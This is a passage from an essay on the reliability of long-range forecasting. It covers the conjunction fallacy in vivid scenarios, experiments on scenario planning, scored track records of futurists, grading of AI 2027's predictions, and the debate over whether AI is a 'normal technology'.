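and the last term can't be more than 1. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when people judge a combination of events to be likelier than one of its parts.

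Each forecaster saw only one version. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that nobody could therefore have taken "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion" by contrast with the other statement. But the design doesn't show which group was further from the truth. Perhaps the first group's estimate of 0.14% was too low because they had overlooked Poland, and the longer version reminded the second group of a real way for relations to collapse.

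People seem much more likely to judge two events together as more probable than one of them alone when the events are linked. Tversky and Kahneman asked students whether a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second cannot be more likely than the first, but 58% chose it. When the age belonged to a different man, only 29% made this error. Scenario writers routinely supply such links, because a story is more convincing when each event helps to explain the next.

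Expertise in the subject did little to prevent this error. In the same paper, 103 doctors ranked a patient's possible symptoms by likelihood. One list, for a woman with blood clots in her lungs, included partial paralysis, which is very unusual in such patients, and partial paralysis together with shortness of breath, a typical symptom. When a combination and its less likely part appeared on the same list, the doctors ranked the combination as more likely 91% of the time on average.

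### Ten likely steps

If each step in a ten-step story is 80% likely given the steps before it, the whole story is only about 11% likely. A reader who judges the story by its typical step will think it more than seven times as likely as it is. For the story to have an even chance, each step would need a probability of about 93%.

People easily lose track of this because each step may be likely once the previous ones have happened. A forecaster may think a diplomatic break is probable if the Soviet Union invades Poland, and then forget to multiply by the small chance of an invasion. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that the higher, conditional estimate acts as an anchor and raises the estimate that both events will happen.

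The 11% is the probability of the whole story, not of its ending. If ten mutually exclusive stories each have a 5% chance and the same ending, that ending has a 50% chance. So critics also make a mistake if they multiply the probabilities of one scenario's steps and dismiss its conclusion as improbable.

### Imagining and explaining

People may overestimate how likely an outcome is merely because they have imagined it. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll had some people imagine Gerald Ford winning and others imagine Jimmy Carter winning. Each group then tended to give the candidate it had imagined winning a better chance. In a study by Lee Ross and colleagues (1977), people read a patient's case history and explained why the patient might later have taken some action, such as committing suicide. They then judged that event more likely, although they knew the researchers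 had no information about what the patient had done.

Kahneman and Tversky (1982) proposed the "simulation heuristic" to explain judgements like these. They suggested that the more easily people can imagine events leading to an outcome, the more likely they think it is. This is often a reasonable guide, since common events are usually easy to imagine, but it misleads people when an event is easy to imagine for some other reason, such as the writer's skill.

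Trying to imagine an event can also make it seem less likely, if the event is hard to picture. Steven Sherman and colleagues (1985) had students imagine catching an invented disease. Students who imagined familiar symptoms, like headaches and aching muscles, thought they were more likely to catch it. Those who struggled to imagine obscure symptoms, like an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to. Readers who try to picture a strange future and can't may therefore come to think it less probable.

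### Tetlock's experts

Philip Tetlock, who spent two decades collecting political forecasts from experts, describes a more elaborate test in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He had experts imagine in detail how different futures for countries such as Canada might come about. The futures were mutually exclusive, so their probabilities should have added up to no more than one. After the exercise they often added up to more, because the experts raised their estimates for the futures they had imagined without lowering the others enough.

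Tetlock called experts who draw on many ideas "foxes" and those who rely on one big idea "hedgehogs". Foxes were usually the better forecasters, but the scenario exercises inflated their probabilities more. They also changed their minds more readily when events surprised them. According to Collins in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, foxes moved about 59% as far as the rules of probability required, and hedgehogs 19%. If an expert should have moved from 30% to 60%, a typical fox would have reached about 48% and a hedgehog about 36%. The openness that helps foxes learn from events may also make them too easily swayed by hypothetical scenarios.

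Suppose an expert assigns four mutually exclusive futures probabilities of 50%, 40%, 35% and 25%, which add up to 150%. Dividing each figure by 1.5 brings the total to 100%. But if a vivid story raised the 50% figure more than the rest, that future's probability will still be too high relative to the others.

### What scenario planning does

Scenario planners use several stories partly to keep people from fixating on one. But *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) found only three earlier experiments on whether scenario planning changes managers' judgement, all of them with students.

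In an experiment by Paul Schoemaker (1993), MBA students forecast quantities such as profit margins and market shares, and gave a range around each forecast. Their ranges were wider after they used scenarios, which is an improvement if the ranges had been too narrow, as people's ranges often are. In another experiment, by Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek (1996), psychology students forecast things like Chicago's murder rate and the world's population over five decades. Those who had read scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group. Schoemaker had no control group, and his students knew more about the subjects of their forecasts, so either difference might explain the conflicting results.

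The third experiment, in Meissner and Wulf's *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (2013), involved 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced the framing bias, which is the tendency to choose differently when only the wording of the options changes. It also improved decision quality, as rated by the students themselves, more than traditional planning tools did. However, people who have just worked through an elaborate method may feel that they decided well even if they didn't.

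Phadnis and colleagues instead tested working experts, including company executives and government planners. They held one-day workshops at three American transport agencies. Two of the agencies had about 15 investments to consider, such as highways and rail lines. The experts said whether the agency should make each investment over the next 30 years, and how sure they were. Each expert then spent the morning on one scenario, chosen largely at random, and the afternoon learning how the investments fared in the other scenarios.

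At one agency, a port, experts had changed 198 of their 285 judgements by the end of the day. But average confidence was 81.1% before the workshop and 81.4% after it, because the increases and decreases nearly cancelled out. After the morning session, opinions tended to follow the scenario. When experts changed their minds about an investment that their group considered useful in its scenario, they became more favourable 63% of the time, compared with 47% for all changed judgements. Some of this difference comes from experts being consistent with their own votes, which determined which investments counted as useful. Even so, the result suggests that planning with a single scenario may bias people towards investments that suit it.

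At another agency, 27 experts chose among more and less flexible strategies for 13 types of infrastructure. The least flexible strategy got 65% of their choices before the workshop and 50% after. Choosing more flexible strategies is sensible if the future is uncertain. But none of these workshops had a control group, so a day of discussion without scenarios, or just answering the questions twice, might have produced some of the same change. The 351 choices came from only 27 people, so they are weaker evidence than 351 independent choices.

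Schoemaker thought that scenarios might widen people's ranges because of the conjunction fallacy. A detailed story makes an extreme outcome seem more likely, so people stretch their ranges to include it, and one bias offsets another. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) report in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* that they failed to reproduce the effect in a similar experiment. In a reply to commentators, Derbyshire and colleagues accept that Schoemaker never directly tested this explanation and that their own result isn't enough to refute it.

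In a newer experiment, *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) deliberately tried to widen people's expectations. They changed a common scenario method to make people expect extreme outcomes, and they report that it worked in a controlled simulation of a planning exercise. This is useful for people who expect too few surprises, but people can also expect too many. To find out whether the method makes people more accurate, researchers would need to compare their forecasts with later events.

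### Accuracy in a forecasting tournament

In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 1,593 people in the tournament's first year to receive no training or about 45 minutes of training in either scenarios or probability. The participants then forecast political events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

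Scenario training improved accuracy slightly overall, but probability training improved it more, and in the second year the researchers kept only probability training. They scored forecasts from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible). In the first week of a question, people working alone scored 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. On a yes-or-no question, the gain from scenario training is like raising the probability given to the correct answer from about 53% to 55%. In the last week of a question, teams with scenario training scored 0.24, slightly worse than untrained teams, which scored 0.22.

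The scenario training taught people to think of more possible futures, but also to avoid predicting too much change. Collins notes in *Better forecasting* that it also taught them to make the probabilities of all the options add up to 100%. The experiment therefore supports imagining alternatives together with checks on the numbers. Because the training didn't consist of reading stories, the experiment provides little evidence about the value of a vivid narrative without those checks.

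### More possibilities, distorted weights

Most of these results are compatible, because a scenario can lead people to consider more futures and also to overestimate the likelihood of one of them. Suppose a planner has never thought about a blockade that cuts off the supply of AI chips, so she in effect gives it no chance. After reading a gripping scenario about one, she gives it a 25% chance. If the real chance is 10%, she is now considering a possibility she had missed, but her estimate has gone from 10 percentage points too low to 15 too high.

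Her inflated probability does little damage if she only uses the scenario to check whether her organisation could cope with a blockade. But if she divides a budget according to her probabilities, she will spend too much on blockades and too little on everything else. Tversky and Kahneman similarly thought that scenarios could usefully stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but could be highly misleading as the main tool for estimating probabilities.

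### Which precautions work?

The best-tested precaution is to estimate the parts of a story before the whole. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what share of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what share had had one and were over 55. They varied how they asked:

| Form of the question | Students who put the combination higher |
|---|---|
| Percentages | 65% |
| Percentages, with an estimate of the share over 55 first | 31% |
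| Numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100 men, with an estimate of the number over 55 first | 11% |

Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that asking about frequencies makes biases like this one disappear, a claim Collins examines at length in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. In this experiment, the bias shrank a lot but did not disappear. The method may also help less with AI, because it is easier to think about 100 men than about 100 versions of a future that will happen only once.

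The evidence for writing several scenarios is weaker. The transport experts' judgements shifted after one scenario and became more flexible after several, but the researchers didn't randomly assign some experts to a single scenario for the whole day. The successful tournament training included making probabilities add up to 100%, but how much this contributed to the gain is unknown.

Planners can also include "something else" among the options, so that people don't assign all the probability to the scenarios. An older experiment suggests that this isn't enough. Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. When the researchers left out several major causes, people should have added the probability of those causes to "all other problems", but they added far too little. A forecaster might do better to set a figure for "something else" before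 reading any scenarios, though these experiments didn't test that.

### From students to AI specialists

AI forecasters are mostly comfortable with numbers, which helps when they can see the error. When the health-survey question was asked in percentages, 28% of advanced students who had taken statistics gave the combination a higher percentage than one of its parts, as did 65% of students without that training. But someone who reads one long scenario about AI has no shorter version to compare it with, and neither did the professionals in Istanbul, who each saw only one version.

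Forecasting transformative AI differs from these studies more in the task than in the people doing it. Transport planners know how freight moves, and the tournament's questions closed after about three months on average, so forecasters could learn from their scores. For an unprecedented event, there is no record to correct an inflated estimate. This is a reason to expect scenarios to have a larger effect, although no study here measured it.

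Specialists may also be less likely to change their minds. At the port, experts who had been certain of a judgement changed it only 37% of the time after the morning session, compared with 71% for all judgements. Researchers who have argued about AI for years may therefore react less to a scenario than a minister new to the subject. The people who write scenarios are a different case because they may spend a year imagining one future. The longest treatment in these experiments was a single day, and Phadnis and colleagues don't know how long even that effect lasts.

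Repeating the Istanbul experiment with AI specialists would be fairly cheap. One group would estimate the chance that AI systems seize control of a major government by 2035. Another would read a detailed account of such a takeover and estimate the chance that events unfold as described. If the second group's average were higher, either its members would have given the story too much weight or the first group would have overlooked something important. To help tell which, the researchers could ask a third group to list every route to such a takeover they could think of, with a probability for each, before reading the story.

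## How earlier predictions turned out

Nobody can score a forecast about life after AGI until AGI exists, but several researchers have compared old predictions about new technology with what happened.

### Three science-fiction writers

Studies of past predictors can easily favour people who became famous for being right. To avoid this, Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* looks at Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who are famous for their fiction. Karnofsky had Arb Research score the predictions in their non-fiction. In about eight weeks, Arb collected 475 files, roughly a third of the three writers' published non-fiction, and extracted every technology prediction it could find.

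Arb and its contractors marked each prediction right, wrong or ambiguous. They also rated its difficulty from 1, for something people already knew, to 5, for something no trend pointed to. Most predictions had no date, so Arb usually gave them the average time span of the same author's dated ones. These are the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead:

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, ignoring ambiguous | Share right, counting ambiguous as wrong |
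|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

In 1964, Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents and books on their phone screens. He also expected ground vehicles to hover a foot or two above the road. On predictions with a difficulty of 4 or 5, he got 10 right and 11 wrong. Clarke got 14 right and 10 wrong, and Heinlein got 1 right and 16 wrong.

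Karnofsky rates Asimov's predictions as impressive, Clarke's as solid and Heinlein's as bad, and calls the overall record "fine". He expects forecasters of transformative AI to do better, because they have spent thousands of hours on the arguments and practised stating probabilities, while the three writers seem mostly to have guessed. Even if AI forecasters only match Asimov, he thinks people should take seriously the idea that this century could be the most important in history. This is a reasonable argument for paying attention, though it would be a poor basis for trusting any particular date.

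### A much harsher count

The software engineer Dan Luu scored predictions by futurists from a Wikipedia list, judging each prediction strictly as written. Ray Kurzweil, known for predicting ever-faster technological progress, got 4 out of 59 right, or 7%. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% and the business author Patrick Dixon 10%. Most of the others made predictions too vague or too distant to score. One of Kurzweil's business partners had cited the same list of Kurzweil's predictions to support an accuracy rate of 86%.

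Luu thinks these futurists failed because they applied one or two big ideas to subjects they barely understood and didn't study their mistakes. He also looked at people whose predictions he remembered as good. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 4.5 out of 9 on predictions mostly 5 to 10 years ahead. Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s gave no clear dates, but they foresaw that the web browser would become a platform more important than any operating system. Luu attributes these successes to deep knowledge of the field, though he admits that choosing people from memory introduces bias. Deep knowledge also isn't enough, since Microsoft's Steve Ballmer had excellent information too when he said the iPhone had no chance of gaining significant market share.

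### How the same record can look good or bad

Kurzweil is the only futurist whose record both Karnofsky and Luu discuss. In 2020, volunteers rated 105 predictions he had made in 1999 about 2019, from 1 for true to 5 for false. Luu averaged the ratings for each prediction and found that only three rounded to "true". *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions*, a reply on LessWrong, applied other rules to the same ratings. Six predictions count as true if the median rating must be 1, and 14 do if the most common rating must be 1. Kurzweil's accuracy therefore ranges from 3% to 13%, depending on how the ratings are combined.

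Suppose someone in 1960 predicted an unlikely event for 2010 and it happened in 2011. Luu counts this as wrong because the prediction gave a date. The reply points out that this error is very different from predicting something for 1965 that still hasn't happened. A company deciding when to build a factory needs Luu's strict rule, but someone who only wants to know which technologies to expect would learn more from a lenient one.

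Scorers also disagree about what counts as a prediction. Arb gave full marks to a passage that said people "may well" use computers to the fullest to foster creativity. Luu would leave it out, because a statement that something may happen can't turn out false. This is a sensible rule for scoring, but it excludes the passages in which futurists admitted doubt, and Luu then criticises futurists for being too certain.

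Easy predictions can also inflate a hit rate. The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his settled bets, largely by betting against people who made extreme claims. Luu observes that Kurzweil's few correct predictions were also mostly safe ones, such as that there would be no giant economic collapse, so even his 7% hit rate may overstate his skill. Arb tried to address this problem by rating the difficulty of predictions, but scorers who know what happened may find it hard to judge how surprising it once seemed.

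The two assessments of Kurzweil's predictions agree more than their tone suggests. Karnofsky reports that the volunteers rated the predictions "false" or "weakly false" almost three times as often as they rated them favourably. He judges Kurzweil's overall record to be between "mediocre" and "fine", partly because the predictions were so bold.

### Why old forecasts teach so little

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for studies of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and concluded that it was hard to learn much of value from them. Many forecasts were too vague. In 1964, for example, forecasters said that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast had to be.

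Even precise forecasts can be hard to judge. One from 1980 put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was wrong as written, but only by about 4%. For other forecasts, Muehlhauser's researchers had to guess the outcome because nobody had published the exact statistic.

Few forecasters said how confident they were. Open Philanthropy (2017) describes Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000* (1967) as one of the most famous and respected products of professional futurism. About 45% of its forecasts came true. Muehlhauser thinks the book expressed 90–95% confidence in them, which would make it grossly overconfident. The same forecasts would have been well calibrated at 45% confidence.

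Forecasters also rarely have a baseline to be compared with. Tetlock's political experts chose among fixed answers, so he could compare them with random choice. Muehlhauser found that their accuracy dropped less on longer-range forecasts than he had assumed, although people often cite Tetlock's work to show that experts do no better than chance beyond five years. Tetlock's 2005 book included only a few ten-year forecasts, because most had not yet come due.

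Accuracy also varies between fields. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) judged about 80% of 1967 forecasts about computers and communication correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. He attributes the difference to trends in cost and capability that were already visible in 1967. This is encouraging for AI, which also has well-measured trends. But Kurzweil relied on computing trends too, and Luu says he overlooked limits on chip performance that undergraduates were already learning about.

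### Ninety-five dates for AI

People who predict when AI will match humans have a reputation for always putting it about 20 years away. The evidence for this comes mainly from Armstrong and Sotala (2012). *How We're Predicting AI* gathered 95 predictions, and the most common answer was 15 to 25 years. It also reported that experts' predictions contradicted one another and looked just like those of non-experts and earlier predictions that had failed.

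The claim about experts does not stand. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) traces it to a mistake in building and reading a spreadsheet, and reports that Armstrong and Sotala agree. The study therefore doesn't establish whether experts do better.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a corrected version of the dataset with only 65 predictions. The median date stayed at 2030, while the mean moved from 2040 to 2046. The sample consists largely of people who chose to announce a date, and they may expect AI sooner than colleagues who say nothing. In the 1970s, Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists, most of whom apparently thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. Armstrong and Sotala seem to have entered his whole survey as one prediction.

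Forecasters can keep pushing back their predicted date for AGI without being biased. Suppose AGI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't yet arrived. The median wait is then 20 years, and it will still be 20 years a decade later if AGI hasn't come. A forecaster who repeats "20 years" may be reasoning correctly, provided that nothing learned in the meantime should change the 3.4%. That assumption would be hard to defend after the last few years of AI progress.

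### Grading Kokotajlo's scenarios

Detailed scenarios contain many claims that people can check within a year or two. Kokotajlo's 2021 post, "What 2026 Looks Like", was accurate about AI products but less so about AI's effects on society. It predicted that companies would turn large models into entertaining but erratic chatbots in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. It was too cautious in predicting that AI would master the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, since Meta's Cicero ranked among the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. It also predicted that AI propaganda and censorship would split the internet into a few ideological territories, but the internet has not divided that neatly.

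*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) is AI Futures Project's assessment of its own scenario, *AI 2027*. It estimates how fast reality is moving compared with the scenario, where 1 means the same speed. As a rough example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading companies reach $500 billion in June, two months later. OpenAI reached that figure in October, after six months, so on this measure reality moved at about 0.33 times the scenario's pace.

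If a measure hasn't reached its predicted level, one can compare its actual gain with the predicted gain. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or 0.19 times the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue exceeded the prediction, reaching about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

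Overall, the authors put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. They averaged by category because 7 of their 15 predictions were about computing power. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%.

The 65% figure delays the scenario's takeoff considerably. In the scenario, takeoff begins about 21 months after April 2025 and ends after 33 months. Dividing both by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, so takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors also expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moves it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

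Most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 also held up, including AI agents that impressed people in demonstrations but often bungled their tasks. The scenario clearly overestimated the leading company's advantage over its American rivals, putting it at three to nine months. The authors now think it was at most two. Some of the successes were easy. For example, the authors admit that their account of how companies write rules for their models was already true when they published it.

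Authors who grade their own predictions may make choices that outsiders would not. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path in the authors' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they originally published, which contained an error. AI's contribution to research fell behind the prediction mainly because the authors had since lowered their estimate of its level in early 2025. One reader of the grading asked in a comment how anyone could score the size of the lead when the authors hadn't said which company was ahead.

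The evidence has since become more favourable to the scenario, and by November 2026 Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of it. In the scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. As a rough outside check, METR examined Anthropic and estimated that its pace had doubled in a year, mostly because of AI. This implies a speed-up of about 1.8 times from that year's improvement in AI, which is close to the scenario's figure but very uncertain.

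In the scenario, the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion in 2026. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September that OpenAI's recurring revenue was near $70 billion a year. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the company was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If the Axios report is right, OpenAI's revenue is ahead of the scenario and its valuation is well behind, the same split as in 2025.

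### Forecasts one year ahead

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI's progress over the coming year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, analysed the 421 responses with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Because the AI Futures Project took part, the analysis is not a fully independent check on its views. Half the respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

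| Measure | Level when people forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55–72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2–24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
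| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

(The ranges show the best scores before and after OpenAI's o3 model.)

The forecasts of test scores were good overall, and two were nearly exact. Epoch was puzzled that SWE-bench scores had not come closer to 90%, and doubted that faulty questions were holding them down. OpenAI audited the test in February 2026. The Decoder reports that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems OpenAI examined had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 of the test's 500 problems, or 16%. These faulty checks may partly explain the apparently slow progress that counted against both the survey and *AI 2027*.

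The forecast for revenue had the largest error in money terms. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure, but that explains only part of the error. Revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year from a true base of about $6.4 billion, while many respondents seem to have expected it to double or triple. These unusually bullish forecasters also expected more than three times as much public concern as there was.

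Forecasters gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for its models in cybersecurity, 65% in autonomy and 30% in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. Epoch says the forecasters' 30% was too low, and their written reasons support that, since many doubted that AI could help non-experts much. The outcome alone wouldn't show it, because events with a 30% chance happen quite often.

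Experts with more moderate views may be less accurate. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) says recent test results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a good reason to raise short-range forecasts of AI capabilities, but a weaker reason to change forecasts of AI's effects on society, which also depend on how people use it.

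### From test scores to takeoff

In Epoch's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher test scores than people who expected them later. The second group was slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant, so a year of good forecasts did little to show which group was right about the longer run. Some sceptics expect scores to rise just as quickly but doubt that the scores are a good guide to whether machines can replace human workers.

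Suppose one theory predicts a fast takeoff and another predicts a long plateau after 2027. If the progress seen in 2025 had a 60% chance of happening under the first theory and a 45% chance under the second, someone who initially thought the theories equally likely should now give the first only a 57% chance of being right. To change that estimate much more, they would need a result that the two theories predict very differently, such as whether research keeps accelerating once AI does most of it.

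Predictions about society have a worse record than predictions about technology. In Arb's data, the three writers were right on 51% of their settled predictions about what technology could do, but on only 35% of those about how it would interact with the economy or culture. The pattern holds for each writer. *Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post based on its author's impressions rather than a systematic survey, likewise says that futurists were much better at judging what would be feasible than at predicting its timing or long-term social consequences. Dixon, for example, correctly expected phone lines to become cheaper, but wrongly concluded that homes would have many of them.

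*AI 2027* has so far been tested only on its easiest predictions, those for 2025. Its most alarming events all come after 2026, and its accuracy about 2025 is little evidence of how governments would behave in them. Its authors guess that even at the end of 2026 it will be hard to be highly confident whether takeoff will begin in 2027.

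## Whether the work is worth doing

A good record on next year's test scores doesn't show that anyone should spend years thinking about life after AGI. The case for doing so has four premises:

1. AI may transform the world within the period that people are now planning for.
2. People must make some important decisions before they have good evidence.
3. Careful speculation improves those decisions.
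4. It does more good than other uses of the same effort.

The argument for doing speculative research now can hold for some questions but not others. For example, it may be worth working out now how to verify a treaty on AI chips, but not who should own distant galaxies.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made the best-known case against the first premise. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy and society. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

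In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that each step, from inventing an AI method to building products with it and getting people to use them, has its own limit on how fast it can happen. For example, the software company Epic built a sepsis prediction tool that seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Errors like this give hospitals a good reason to adopt AI slowly. People may also use AI only lightly where little is at stake. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

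The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the boldest users, not the most cautious, set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may still lack a good sepsis tool, but the paper cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. In *AI 2027*, the project's scenario, the users who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces.

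This reply is stronger for AI research than for the rest of the economy, where people can use AI without reorganising their institutions, as when a doctor asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan. The two sides mainly disagree about whether automated research would produce AI capable enough to overcome the remaining obstacles.

*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* agree about more than their titles suggest. In July 2025, members of both teams spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. In a joint essay in *Asterisk*, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they agree that AI will be a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. They also agree that strong AGI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it within a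 decade. Both teams thought it would probably not arrive before 2029. The *AI 2027* team has since moved its forecasts earlier, so the two teams may now agree on less.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) calls the normal technology framework "correct and useful unless/until there's a discontinuity". He and Kapoor have acknowledged that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning that it designs and develops its own successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable but could happen before most institutions are prepared.

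Others are more sceptical. *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (Newport, 2026) says that nobody knows how to build superintelligence or even whether it is possible. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that intelligence isn't a single quantity, and that any system's knowledge is limited by what it can learn from observation and experiment. Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that later models will at some point exceed people. That answers the first half of Pinker's objection, but "at some point" could fall after the planning period if the need for experiments slows progress.

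Newport is right that no one has a proven method for building superintelligence. But if nobody knows whether superintelligence is possible, it is hard to be nearly certain that it won't arrive soon. Transformative AI also doesn't require superintelligence, and the premise is only that AI *may* transform the world.

### What can wait

Many decisions can wait for evidence. Sarma and colleagues suggest, for example, that governments can hold off expanding support for displaced workers until wages and employment change. But governments need to start setting up that support earlier, because retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years of legislation and administration. Security measures also have to come early, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat once it exists, even if nobody sells it.

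Preparing too early also has drawbacks. Sarma and colleagues point out that badly designed rules can favour large companies over start-ups and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions people never pursued. These harms are harder to see than a disaster, so someone who always compares them with a possible catastrophe can justify almost any precaution.

Narayanan and Kapoor think it is futile to look too far ahead. They say it would have been useful at the start of the industrial revolution to imagine an industrial world, but nobody could have predicted electricity or computers. The AI Futures team replies that people often regret their predecessors' failure to prepare, citing the overuse of antibiotics and the shortage of housing in big cities. But people could largely foresee those problems, whereas nobody in 1770 could usefully have prepared for computers. The reply therefore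 supports work on risks that people can already describe in some detail.

A newer reason to wait is that AI may soon do this research itself. If AI will eventually put a hundred times as much thought into a question as people can today, working on that question now would add very little, unless someone needs the answer before the AI is ready. In 2026, researchers on AI strategy debated which questions need answers that early. Likely examples are which checks on political power will stop working once officials rely on AI, and how to build AI tools that help people reason well. Questions about governing outer space or making deals with very advanced AI systems can probably wait.

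But the help may not arrive in time. If the chance that it will is 50%, work done today keeps about half its value. At 90% it keeps about a tenth, which could still justify working on an unusually important question. 80,000 Hours' *Macrostrategy research*, a careers guide, warns against relying on early automation because AI's abilities develop unevenly. AI might become excellent at engineering well before anyone can trust its judgement about strategy. More thinking would also do little to speed up some preparations, such as installing equipment to detect new pathogens or persuading governments to cooperate.

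### From "if" to "when"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann attacked speculative ethics in a 2007 paper about nanotechnology. He argued that people who write it start by supposing a technology might become possible, discuss what people would then have to do, and end up treating the technology as if it will arrive. As a result, he thought, an imagined future displaces present problems and wastes ethical concern, which he considered a scarce resource.

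It is easy to make this mistake about AI. Suppose someone writes that if AI takes over most jobs, governments will need a new way to give people an income. After 40 pages on how to design the payments, readers will probably be thinking about the payments rather than whether AI will take over most jobs. The experiments on vivid scenarios give Nordmann some support, because they show that imagining a future can make it seem more likely.

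Rebecca Roache, another philosopher, replied in 2008. She argued, roughly, that keeping speculative scenarios out of ethics would not improve people's priorities, because people have to consider possible futures to work out which issues matter and what they value. Calling a scenario too far-fetched to discuss is already a judgement about it, and others may want to examine the reasons. But people who explore these scenarios still need to keep in view that their conclusions are conditional, as Karnofsky does fairly well in his nearcasts.

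Narayanan and Kapoor make a related complaint in an essay listed in *At a glance*, where they describe how speculation "gets laundered through pseudo-quantification". An analyst assigns a 10% probability to an "if", and officials then treat the figure as a measurement.

They also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative risk", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show whether it is. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements settled the matter. More observation is much less likely to settle whether there will be a nuclear war in the next decade, because that depends on events that haven't happened yet.

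The AI Futures Project doubts the distinction. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ranged from 16% to 40%. Narayanan and Kapoor also take the erosion of social trust seriously as a risk, although nobody knows whether AI will make trust better or worse. The AI Futures team compares them to people who played down COVID-19 in early March 2020 because predictions of a pandemic still depended on unproven assumptions.

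Narayanan and Kapoor's definition of "speculative" is a good argument for studying a risk, though the team reads the word as a reason to neglect one, because research is most useful where it can settle an open question. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major goal, for instance by monitoring AI failures and funding research into how criminals use AI. They would put more of the effort into observation and less into imagining superintelligence.

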